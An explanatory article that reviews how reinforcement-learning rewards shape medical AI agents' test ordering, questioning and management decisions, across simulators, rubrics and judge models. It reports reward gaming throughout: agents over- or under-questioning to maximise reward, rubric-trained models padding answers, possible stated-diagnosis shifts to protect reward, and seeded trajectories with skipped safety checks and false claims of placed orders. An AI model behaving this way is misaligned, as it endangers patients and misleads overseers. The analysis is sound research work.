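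The SIFT comparison doesn't test this claim. It has four versions of the same model: the untrained one, two trained with SIFT, and one trained to uncover as many facts as possible, whether important or not. The last version found more facts, and more of them were irrelevant, but it was rewarded for how many facts it found, not for accuracy. DiagAgent's results are better evidence about accuracy rewards, and they suggest the opposite.

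The researchers also looked at which kind of evidence went with a correct diagnosis. They had the same model, GPT-5.1, make a diagnosis from the evidence from each of the four versions, so any differences came from the evidence. In a statistical model of 324 attempts, the only significant predictor of a correct diagnosis was the share of facts found that were hallmarks of the disease. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that share multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5.

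This is less surprising than it sounds, because the scoring model had the correct diagnosis when it labelled facts as hallmarks, so those facts were bound to point towards the right disease. The total share of facts uncovered was also positively associated with success (p = 0.077), and a larger study might confirm the association.

SIFT improved accuracy by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points for the two models on the two sets of cases, but the benefit depended on the disease. The smaller model, Qwen3-32B, was the best of all the models tested at diagnosing an inflamed gallbladder, where imaging can settle the question, but the worst at diagnosing pancreatitis, where doctors have to combine several pieces of evidence.

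### One patient under two rewards

One published case in Li and colleagues' collection shows how two of these rewards can favour different workups. A 76-year-old man had a week of abdominal pain and vomiting. A CT scan showed an abnormal passage from his gallbladder to his duodenum (the first part of the small intestine) and a mass further along the duodenum. Doctors then passed a camera down his throat and found an 8 cm gallstone blocking the duodenum. This rare type of blockage is called Bouveret syndrome.

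The facts in this case have a total weight of 16. The CT scan supplies 12 points, the camera examination (endoscopy) supplies 4, and the blood tests supply none.

Suppose an agent can already name the disease after the CT scan. LA-CDM's price list has no endoscopy, so assume that it costs the same as a CT scan, or 0.13. A liver panel costs 0.04. Counting the diagnosis as a turn, the rewards are:

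| Tests before the correct diagnosis | Diagnosis only | LA-CDM's formula | SIFT's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scan | 1 | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| CT scan and endoscopy | 1 | 0.74 | 1.48 |
| CT scan, endoscopy and liver panel | 1 | 0.70 | 1.47 |

LA-CDM's reward formula favours stopping after the scan, while SIFT's favours going on to the endoscopy. The endoscopy doesn't change the diagnosis, but SIFT rewards it because seeing the stone counts as a hallmark finding. Both formulas discourage ordering the liver panel, though SIFT's penalty for it is less than 0.01.

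If the scan alone were less conclusive, the two formulas could agree. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time after the scan and 95% after both tests, and a wrong answer earns 0. Under LA-CDM's formula, the agent would earn an average of 0.67 by stopping after the scan and 0.69 by adding the endoscopy.

### Credit for tests that help

Hsu and colleagues tried to reward useful tests without paying for every test in the original report. Their starting point was an overlap score:

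overlap = (tests both ordered and in the report) / (tests ordered, in the report, or both)

Case reports include redundant tests and tests that doctors ordered to manage the patient rather than to reach the diagnosis. An agent can raise its score for overlap with the report by ordering these tests even when it could already make the diagnosis.

The researchers therefore withheld credit for a test if the agent's leading diagnosis got worse after the result. They measured this with a medical knowledge graph, a network linking related diseases and other medical concepts. If the leading diagnosis is two links from the right disease before a scan and four links afterwards, the agent gets no credit for the scan. If the distance stays the same or shrinks, the agent gets credit as long as the scan appears in the report.

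Suppose a report contains five tests and the agent orders four, three of which are in the report. The overlap score is 3/6, or 0.50. If the leading diagnosis got worse after one of those three, the new score is 2/6, or 0.33. This credit is capped at 0.4 in the total reward so that it doesn't outweigh the diagnosis.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters under three versions of the reward:

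| Credit for tests | Accuracy on MedR-Bench, an existing test set | Accuracy on 300 rare-disease cases | Tests followed by a worse leading diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% | Not reported |
| Overlap | 75% | 73% | 15.2% |
| Overlap, with no credit after a worse diagnosis | 77% | 73% | 4.6% |

Credit for tests improved accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points over the diagnosis reward alone, a much bigger gain than in DiagAgent. The difference between the two kinds of credit is small enough to be due to chance.

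The fall from 15.2% to 4.6% in the share of tests followed by a worse leading diagnosis is harder to interpret. The share followed by a better one hardly changed (from 34.7% to 35.1%), while the share followed by no change rose from about 50% to 60%. The agent may have chosen fewer misleading tests, or it may have learned to change its stated diagnosis less often, which would also protect its reward.

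The paper reports only accuracy for the diagnosis-only version, so it doesn't show whether diagnosis-only rewards lead to over-testing. The researchers priced the final version's tests on 100 of the rare-disease cases. It took 4.1 turns and ordered $1,011 of tests per case, up from 3.0 turns and $841 before any training. Its accuracy on those cases rose from 46% to 70%. OpenAI's o3-mini took about as many turns, ordered $1,162 of tests per case and was right 62% of the time. MedAction's instructions also included the guidance that two to four tests are usually enough, which probably kept its workups short.

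During development, the agent ordered the same common panels whatever the patient's symptoms were, unless a setting encouraged varied choices. The researchers fixed this by changing the training algorithm, without changing the reward. They also tried giving partial credit for diagnoses similar to the right one, but the agent soon settled on wrong diseases in the right organ system.

### Longer investigations in TrustMed-RL

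TrustMed-RL's investigations grew much longer during training. "Productive" actions in the table are those that revealed something new.

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Workup turns | Productive actions | Available test findings obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8B model | 16.3% | 5.6 | 4.7 | 31% |
| After imitation | 24.7% | 10.2 | 7.7 | 57% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37.1% | 17.8 | 8.5 | 73% |
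| GPT-5, for comparison | 54.2% | 12.8 | 8.5 | 63% |

Reinforcement learning added 7.6 workup turns per case but only 0.8 productive actions, and brought the agent close to its limit of 20 turns. Literature searches explain some of the increase, since they use a turn without revealing anything about the patient, but the agent could make at most three per case. Productive actions also include interview questions, so the figures don't show exactly how many workup turns were wasted. GPT-5 took as many productive actions in five fewer turns.

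This is the clearest sign of excessive investigation in the five systems, but a diagnosis-only reward didn't cause it. TrustMed-RL's reward for a correct diagnosis is up to ten times as large when the agent has collected every imaging report, and there is no penalty for ordering a test. The limit on workup turns also rose from 10 to 20 as training went on.

The longer investigations had some value. When Zhan and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct only if the agent had obtained at least half of the available test findings, TrustMed-RL scored 32.5% and GPT-4o 25.7%. Without that condition, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate. Two senior physicians reviewed 200 cases in which the agent's diagnosis was right, and gave 83% of them at least 4 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the conclusion.

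### Tests that the original doctors never ordered

An agent's incentive to order extra tests also depends on how the simulator responds when the patient's record has no result for a requested test. In LA-CDM and MedAction, the simulator tells the agent that the test is unavailable. The request uses up a step and adds nothing to the diagnosis, so even an agent that isn't penalized for testing has little reason to order tests the doctors didn't. Bani-Harouni and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can only learn to choose more efficiently among the tests the doctors ordered. Their experiment therefore provides only weak evidence about whether removing the penalty leads to over-testing.

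DiagGym avoids this by generating a result for any test. Three doctors reviewed 100 of its simulated cases, and at least two of them found the results coherent in 95.

SIFT's simulator also invented results, with less success. One patient had swallowed mercury, and his record contained only a urine measurement. In 16 attempts, the agent asked for a blood measurement, and the results ranged from normal to a level the simulator described as needing immediate intervention. Another patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. The simulator twice invented a CT scan that found no gallstones, and both times the agent reached the wrong diagnosis. Li and colleagues tried making the simulator refuse requests for results missing from the record, but the agents then received too little information to learn from.

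### No reward for treatment

None of the five systems trains an agent to treat patients. DiagAgent, LA-CDM and MedAction can only order tests and give a diagnosis. SIFT's agents write their requests freely, so one could ask for a treatment, but SIFT defines the actions as diagnostic and the reward has no term for treatment.

In the Bouveret case, the doctors also tried to break up the gallstone during the endoscopy, but failed. This mattered a great deal for the patient, whose duodenum was still blocked, but it has a weight of 0 in SIFT's list of facts because it doesn't help confirm the diagnosis.

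TrustMed-RL's option to defer to a human comes closest to a management decision. The agent is meant to defer when an image shows the wrong body part or the wrong kind of scan, or when several models have repeatedly failed to solve the case. Deferring a case as too hard earned 0.15 early in training and 0.45 later if those models had failed to solve it, but lost 0.05 if they hadn't. A wrong diagnosis after some investigation usually earned 0. So when the agent was unsure whether it could solve a case, a wrong diagnosis was safer for its reward than an unnecessary referral, though it may be much worse for the patient.

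Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of wrong-body-part images that the agent caught, from 73% after imitation learning to 53%. The option to defer doesn't specify where or how soon the patient should be seen, so the reward is the same whether the patient needs an ambulance or an appointment next month.

Qiu and colleagues describe a case in which this gap could have been fatal. A woman's ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) had ruptured and was bleeding, and her circulation was already unstable. DiagAgent ordered a pregnancy test and a pelvic ultrasound, and quickly reached the right diagnosis. But it did nothing to stabilise her and didn't alert the surgeons, the two steps that the doctors' rubric weighted most heavily. Alerting the surgeons would not have increased its reward, and the researchers say that emergency treatment was outside its intended scope.

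## A simulated clinic experiment: rewards for the final decision that taught a model to ask too little

The agents trained on patient records and published cases could order tests, but they never had to treat anyone. Murphy and Saenz trained a model in three simulated clinics, where it starts each case with very little information, asks for one finding at a time and then commits to a decision about care. Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best way to question each patient and compare the model's questions with it.

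### Three clinics and one reward

| Clinic | Decision | Findings the model can ask about | Final actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill | Whether to renew a blood pressure drug or an anti-inflammatory painkiller | 12 | 5, including approving the refill and changing the dose |
| Acute workup | What to do about chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5, including admission and emergency treatment |
| Dosing | How strongly to thin a patient's blood | 6 | 3 (no treatment, reduced or full intensity) |

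Each patient has a hidden state. In the first two clinics it is the level of risk (none, moderate or high), and in the third it is a combination of clotting risk and bleeding risk. The simulator reports only whether a finding is present or absent. The reward is

R = U[state][action] − 0.03 × (number of questions)

where U is a table of values that the researchers chose for each action in each hidden state.

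In one example, an adult arrives with chest pain and is at high risk. The best policy asks about a blood test for heart damage, the ECG, breathlessness and blood pressure. All four are abnormal, so it chooses emergency treatment. The reported reward of 0.83 implies that this action is worth 0.95 for a high-risk patient:

R = 0.95 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.83

A model that chose emergency treatment after one question would earn a reward of 0.92, despite having much less evidence for its decision. But guessing earns less on average, because emergency treatment earns a lower reward when the patient doesn't need it.

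Before each question, the best policy works out how each possible answer would change its decision. It asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than 0.03. In the acute workup it asks about 3.9 questions per patient, and its average reward is 0.161 higher than that of the best policy that asks nothing.

This reward differs from a diagnosis-only reward because it scores a final action, which can be a treatment or a disposition, and penalizes questions. The experiment therefore tests the usual remedy for excessive testing, but it can't isolate the penalty's effect because Murphy and Saenz didn't train an otherwise identical model without the penalty.

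### Fewer questions and worse results in emergencies

The researchers used GRPO to train MedGemma-4B, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 simulated patients per clinic. They tested it on 60 new patients, with 12 attempts per patient. They call the reward above "outcome-only", although it includes the charge for questions.

In the acute workup, training raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.285, but the average for high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. The model already asked too few questions before training, at 2.5 per patient. Afterwards it asked 1.8, fewer than half as many as the best policy.

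For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best policy asked four questions, chose emergency treatment and earned a reward of 0.83. In 6 of its 12 attempts, the trained model asked one question and admitted the patient, which earned 0.17. Admission is reasonable for many patients with abdominal pain, but this patient needed immediate treatment.

The fall in the high-risk average is weak evidence on its own, because the test set contained only two high-risk patients. For one of them, at least one of the model's 12 attempts before training came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward, and one of the three training runs lost that success. The drop in questions is more reliable, because it was measured across all 60 patients and varied little between runs (standard deviation 0.11).

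The size of the loss also depends on the table's invented values. No clinical expert validated them, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.17 doesn't measure how much harm a real patient would suffer.

### Why the model may have stopped asking

Careful questioning was worthwhile despite the penalty for each question, since the best policy asked 3.9 questions under the same penalty. The trained model settled on a policy that earned less reward than the best one.

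One possible reason is that emergencies are rare. In a larger test set from the same simulator, 14 of 200 patients (7%) were at high risk. If a model lost 0.66 on each of them, as in the abdominal case, its average reward would fall by 0.046. Asking every patient two fewer questions would raise it by 0.06. A model could therefore gain by dropping two questions even if it then mishandled every emergency, as long as its decisions for other patients didn't get worse.

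GRPO can also magnify the effect of a small penalty for each question. Suppose all eight attempts at an emergency wrongly end with admission, seven after two questions and one after a single question. The seven earn 0.14 and the other earns 0.17. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is only about 0.01, the shorter attempt has an advantage of about +2.6. A lone attempt that recognised the emergency would have the same advantage if the other seven earned 0.17. So when a model makes the same mistake in every attempt, the question penalty trains it to make that mistake sooner. Raising the penalty for missed emergencies wouldn't help in such a group, because all eight rewards would fall by the same amount.

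Murphy and Saenz emphasise a different problem, that a reward given only at the end doesn't single out the useful questions. This can suppress questions even when asking them carries no penalty. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyses models that solve maths problems by running code. If wrong attempts contain more tool calls than right ones, training can discourage tool calls overall, including those that worked. Suppose four correct attempts ask one question each and four wrong attempts ask four each. If each question gets an advantage of +1 in a correct attempt and −1 in a wrong one, the total is 4 − 16 = −12. A model that asks more questions when a case is hard could therefore learn to ask fewer. In the maths experiment, however, the model kept using tools about as often, and more of its calls failed.

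Two other projects did see tool use fall. In *ParaVT* (2026), a video-analysis agent went from 2.5 tool calls per attempt to none by the seventh training step, even though it was not penalised for using tools. In *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (2026), Jeong found that medical agents drifted towards long, single-turn answers and used their tools less. Jeong attributes this to rewards that arrive only at the end of a case. The penalty for questions in the simulated clinics may therefore have worsened the problem without being its only cause.

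Models can also learn to do too much. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning When Not to Act* that models rewarded for correct answers learned to run code or search the web for trivial questions. They warn that a uniform penalty on tool calls can also suppress useful ones on hard problems, so they reduce the reward for extra calls mainly on problems where most attempts succeed. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this cut tool calls by 18% compared with GRPO and improved accuracy. A similar rule in a clinic would barely penalize questions about patients the model usually mismanages, but the researchers tested theirs only on mathematics and general knowledge.

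### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Murphy and Saenz tried to fix the missing information about individual questions with a process reward. The simulator knows how common each finding is in each hidden state, so after every answer it can update the probability of each state. It measures the remaining uncertainty as entropy:

H = −sum of p × ln(p)

Entropy is zero when one state is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. The credit for a question is the entropy before the answer minus the entropy after it. The training reward becomes

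training reward = U[state][action] − 0.03 × (number of questions) + λ × (total fall in entropy)

where λ sets the weight of the credit. If an answer changes the odds between two states from 50:50 to 90:10, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33. With λ = 0.2, the question earns about 0.07, more than its cost of 0.03. With λ = 0.03 it earns about 0.01, so asking it still lowers the reward unless it improves the final decision.

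The researchers used the extra credit only in training and tested every model with the original formula. The acute workup results were:

| Training | Average reward, all patients | Average reward, high-risk patients | Moderate-risk patients with a near-best attempt | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
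| With credit for reducing uncertainty | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, step 40 | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, final | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

The second and third rows are averages of three training runs, and the others come from one model each. An attempt is near-best if it earns within 0.03 of the best policy's reward, and only one of 12 attempts has to be near-best. This test is generous, because if each attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of 12 would succeed 72% of the time.

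The benefit was clearest for the 35 moderate-risk patients, among whom the share with a near-best attempt rose from 38% to 67%. But the model still asked only 2.1 questions on average, and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the high-risk patients. The credit seems to have taught it to choose better questions but not to ask enough of them.

### Why the credit needs tuning

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. Each situation gets a score, called its potential, and the added reward for each step is the change in potential. Over a whole episode, most of these changes cancel, leaving only the difference between the final and starting potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the final potential must be zero, or an agent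 may learn to choose a worse ending because it has a higher potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more general condition, that the final term must not depend on the agent's actions.

The credit for reducing uncertainty doesn't meet this condition. Its total is the entropy at the start minus the entropy when the model commits, and the final entropy depends on what the model asked. A large enough λ can therefore make it worthwhile to keep asking after the right decision is clear. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that their credit may change the best policy.

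A correction at the end of the case would restore the guarantee, but every attempt at a case would then receive the same total credit, and GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group's average. In this set-up, the credit can influence training only by changing what the model is rewarded for, so its weight matters.

The dosing clinic shows how much. The best policy there asks about 2.8 questions per patient.

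| Weight of the credit (λ) | Questions per patient | Attempts with only one question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

A useful question in this clinic lowers entropy by about 0.33, so the credit offsets the 0.03 penalty for asking it when λ is at least 0.03 / 0.33, or about 0.09. This explains why a weight of 0.03 changed little and why 0.1 brought the average close to the best policy's. A weight of 0.2 made the model ask too many questions here, although the model still asked too few at that weight in the acute workup.

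Even at 0.1, the model had not clearly learned when to stop. If it asked one question in 62% of attempts and averaged 2.67 overall, it must have averaged about 5.4 in the rest, nearly all of the six available findings. The untrained model's average was also close to the best policy's, but the number of questions it asked was even more uneven across attempts.

The version that asked the fewest questions had the highest average reward, which complicates the case for asking more. It also did best for patients at high risk of a clot. Murphy and Saenz attribute results like this to a policy that treats aggressively without assessing the patient first. But questions add little value in this clinic, where the best policy beats a fixed action by only 0.075. Each version was also trained only once, so the small differences in reward may be due to chance.

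Another weakness of the credit is that a finding can reduce uncertainty without affecting the decision. A finding can also increase uncertainty when it matters most. Suppose a patient seems to have a 5% chance of an emergency, and an alarming finding raises it to 50%. Entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.69, so under the formula as written the question loses credit unless later answers resolve the uncertainty. Murphy and Saenz suggest instead rewarding questions for how much they improve the expected decision.

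*ProMed* (2025) also rewards medical questions for the information they provide, but it accounts for how facts work together. Other process rewards have different weaknesses. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned process credit for its critiques learned to repeat the same ones, and its outcome reward fell. In the simulated clinics, repeating a question earns no credit because the answer is already known.

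### Separating questions from decisions

Murphy and Saenz also trained a version in two phases. In the first, the model could only ask questions and was rewarded for gathering enough evidence to identify the hidden state. In the second, it chose an action using only that evidence and was rewarded according to the action's value. Separating the phases keeps the model from directly trading decision quality for fewer questions.

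At step 40 of 60, this version had the best results for the two high-risk patients, with an average reward of 0.248 and a near-best attempt for each. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 0.158 and only one patient still had a near-best attempt. The researchers picked step 40 using the test patients, so its results are probably too optimistic.

The model kept asking extra questions after the benefit had ended. It asked 4.4 questions per patient at step 40 and 5.0 at the end, compared with the best policy's 3.9. The number of low-risk patients with a near-best attempt fell from 11 of 23 (48%) to one (4%). The model could choose the right action and still miss the 0.03 margin for a near-best attempt by asking two more questions than the best policy.

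### Reward training after careful examples

For the refill clinic, Murphy and Saenz trained the model on 800 example conversations that demonstrated careful questioning before they used any rewards.

| Training | Average reward, all patients | Average reward, high-risk patients | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| Examples | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Examples, then outcome-only reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
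| Examples, then reward with uncertainty credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

The examples improved care for high-risk patients but led to unnecessary questions for low-risk ones, which lowered the overall average. Reward training then removed questions for everyone. The overall average rose above its starting point, but the high-risk average fell below the untrained model's. Giving credit for reducing uncertainty only delayed the high-risk decline. At an early checkpoint, the model with the credit averaged 0.205 for high-risk patients, while the one without it had fallen to −0.007.

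This experiment is small, with seven high-risk patients and one training run per version, but it repeats the pattern from the acute workup in a different clinic and from a different starting point.

Reward training also failed to make up for missing examples. A model trained for the acute workup on examples with only 30% of the usual high-risk cases averaged 0.337 over 200 test patients but −0.285 over the 14 at high risk. After further training with the uncertainty credit, the model avoided its worst decisions more often, and the high-risk average rose to 0.092. But it almost never handled an emergency well, and the number of high-risk patients with a near-best attempt fell from all 14 to two. When the examples included no high-risk cases, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO would have had no successful attempts to reinforce.

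Reward training doesn't always undo careful examples. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a model to follow conversations between ambulance crews and patients, and to decide when to name a diagnosis. One part of the reward gives +1 if the first diagnosis is right, −4.5 if it is wrong and −1.5 if the model never gives one. On this part alone, a diagnosis is better than silence only if its probability p of being right satisfies

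p − 4.5(1 − p) > −1.5

which means p must be above about 55%. Other parts reward early correct diagnoses and penalise any diagnosis given before the crew has begun its assessment.

The model's first diagnosis was right in 41.7% of 60 simulated emergencies with reward training alone, and in 75% with examples alone. When reward training was added after the examples, accuracy stayed at 75% and the correct diagnoses came slightly earlier. Unlike the model in the refill clinic, this one only listened while the crew asked the questions, so it could not increase its reward by asking fewer.

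## Grading treatment and test orders as well as the diagnosis

The simulated clinics could reward a final action because Murphy and Saenz had written a table that gave every action a value. Real patient records have no such table, so researchers have tried four other ways to score management plans. They compare a plan with what the patient's doctors did, mark it against a rubric, rate every action a doctor might take, or check it against clinical guidelines. Most of this work tests finished models, but some researchers have also used these scores in training.

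### Matching the treatment in a case report

The simplest method takes the recorded treatment as the right answer, just as a diagnosis-only reward takes the recorded diagnosis. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for the 496 treatment cases in MedR-Bench. The model receives the whole case, including the confirmed diagnosis, and proposes a treatment. A language model then searches the web for relevant information and uses both the results and the recorded treatment to mark the proposal right or wrong.

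Suppose a case report describes a man with Bouveret syndrome, the gallstone blockage mentioned earlier, whose surgeons removed the stone. A model recommends trying to break up the stone through an endoscope first. The plan is reasonable, and the web search may help the judge recognise that, but it isn't what the surgeons did. The model earns 1 or 0 depending on how strictly the judge requires its plan to match theirs.

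In early 2025 the best model proposed the right treatment in only 31% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same on treatment but 90% on diagnosis when it had all the test results. Part of this gap may exist because the judge marked some reasonable treatment plans wrong. Qiu and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that developers have already concentrated on exam questions, and diagnosis with all the results available resembles those questions.

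These models are now old, but *Medmarks* (2026) still includes MedR-Bench among its tests. Ben Shoham and colleagues used a similar method for training, with their questions about the next step in care.

### Marking with a doctor's rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 doctors wrote its 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model decides whether the reply meets it. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the calculation:

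score = (points for all the criteria met, including negative points) / (total of the positive points)

One conversation consists of the words "My baby has a fever." A rubric for it might look like this, although these criteria and points are invented:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent care if the baby is under three months old | +10 |
| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | +5 |
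| Lists other warning signs | +5 |
| Explains how to keep the baby comfortable | +5 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −8 |

A reply that gives the urgent advice and asks the baby's age earns 15 of 25 points, or 60%. A reply that leaves out the urgent advice but meets the other three positive criteria also earns 60%. Recommending aspirin would lower either score to 28%.

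In 2026, OpenAI released a harder test, HealthBench Professional, which covers medical consultations, documentation and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. OpenAI built the test and ran the comparison. More recently, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reported scores of 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 for Claude Opus 5, both without extended reasoning. Those scores include a penalty of about 3 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. None of these figures separates management from the other tasks.

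Researchers also train on HealthBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) used 4,000 of its conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. At OpenAI, doctors have reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and their feedback becomes rubrics. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these rubrics as a way to measure its models.

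### Rating every possible action

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based the NOHARM test, described in *First, do NOHARM*, on 100 written questions from primary care doctors to specialists at Stanford. For each case they collected good and bad responses, 4,249 in all. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. Actions rated 7 or more belong in the plan, and those rated 3 or less do not. Leaving out an action rated 9 or carrying out one rated 1 could cause severe harm. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

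The main score combines two weighted percentages. Precision is the share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection, suppose the doctors rate an antibiotic 8, a urine test 7, advice on when to come back 7 and an opioid painkiller 2. The weights are then 8, 1, 1 and 8.

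| Plan | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine test and advice, no antibiotic | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Antibiotic only | 100% | 80% | 89% |
| Antibiotic and opioid | 50% | 80% | 62% |

The doctors could also mark actions as equivalent, so any of several suitable antibiotics would count. This handles cases with more than one acceptable plan better than a single reference treatment does.

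In one of the cases, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both recognised the reaction as severe. GPT-5.5 stopped the next dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini recommended giving the drug again, more slowly and with other medicines to reduce the reaction. Both would earn the same reward for recognising the reaction.

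In the 2026 version of the study, individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the systems' severe errors, which agrees with the audit of 300 patient cases. *IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from bad advice in all six models it tested. However, NOHARM's automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the reply only implied it, so some of these omissions may be less serious than they appear.

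NOHARM is meant for testing models, not for training them. The researchers did fine-tune a small model on its public cases, but only to see what cheating would look like. The model became nearly perfect on those cases and did much worse on the private ones. Training on this kind of score would take far more cases, and the first 100 required 12,747 ratings from doctors.

### Checking guidelines over several visits

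AMIE is Google's experimental medical chatbot. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) compared how AMIE and primary care doctors managed each patient over three visits, including how well they followed clinical guidelines.

A hypothetical 50-year-old patient has a high blood pressure reading. At the first visit, a grader might look for a plan to confirm it with home measurements, and at the second, for a first drug. If the pressure was still high at the third visit, a good plan would be to check that the patient was taking the drug before adding another. A model that correctly diagnosed high blood pressure at the second visit would still have to earn most of the points.

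AMIE managed patients at least as well as the doctors overall, and its decisions followed the guidelines more closely at all three visits. But according to the paper, guidelines often don't suit a particular clinic, and experienced clinicians depart from them more often than novices do. A reward for following guidelines could therefore discourage some good decisions. Google used this grading to evaluate AMIE, and using it for training would require simulated patients who return for later visits.

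### Errors that leave the answer unchanged

An AI agent that places orders in a patient's record can take a dangerous step and still finish with the right order. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested whether automatic graders detect such steps. Ghafouri took 193 correct trajectories from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one of eight types of error: the wrong patient, dose, unit or code, an ignored test result, a skipped laboratory check, a misreported value, or a false claim to have placed an order.

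In some tasks, the agent should look up a patient's potassium level before ordering more potassium. Ghafouri deleted the lookup and kept the order. The order was still correct for that patient, and the benchmark's grader passed all 38 trajectories with a skipped check. An agent that learned to skip the lookup could give potassium to someone who already had too much.

Six language models also judged the trajectories. Each model's detection score is the share of faulty trajectories it flagged minus the share of the matching correct ones it flagged, so a model that flags everything scores zero.

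| What the judges saw | Detection score, errors that left the answer unchanged | Correct trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 56% |
| Answer and the agent's actions | 0.49 | 44% |
| Answer, actions, the record's responses and the agent's reasoning | 0.80 | 8% |

The record's responses improved detection. The agent's reasoning did not improve it overall, and made the judges worse at noticing misreported values. MedGemma, the only medical model among the judges, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none.

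Ghafouri also wrote a rule-based checker that used the full record. It caught 71% of the errors, a majority of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The checker found every skipped laboratory check but missed all the wrong codes, which the judges' majority caught.

The 97% figure would probably be lower in real use. Ghafouri kept correct trajectories only if they had passed the checker, so the checker could not raise a false alarm on any of them. The tasks were also short, with one error each. If only 1% of trajectories contained an error, about three-quarters of the best single judge's warnings would be false.

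Skipped checks were also rare in unaltered runs. Of the 587 that the grader passed, the checker flagged nine, all because the agent had not looked up a laboratory result. But reinforcement learning could make a rare shortcut common if the shortcut saved effort without lowering the reward. Some developers already train with such judges. Ghafouri cites Doctor-R1, an agent whose reward includes a judge's safety score after every turn.

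### Models that learn to list everything

A model can raise its rubric score by adding sensible sentences without making better decisions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this happening in medical training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, using rubrics that added up points, then used HealthBench to measure "coverage" and "appropriateness". Coverage is the score on each conversation's own detailed criteria. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that doctors had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the reply states an emergency referral clearly.

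| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with points only if the whole group holds | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that cancels its points | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a user wrote that a baby had a fever, the model trained on summed points replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. In another case, its advice to call 911 came more than 2,000 characters into the answer.

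The researchers could see this incentive before any training, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them. Naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change from a harmless rewording. Adding an unnecessary, risky test did not lower the reward.

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but shortening the answers recovered almost none. A version that gave partial credit for each group did about as well as the all-or-nothing version, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. None of the versions in the table matched the untrained model's appropriateness, although that model's cautious answers missed most of the detailed criteria.

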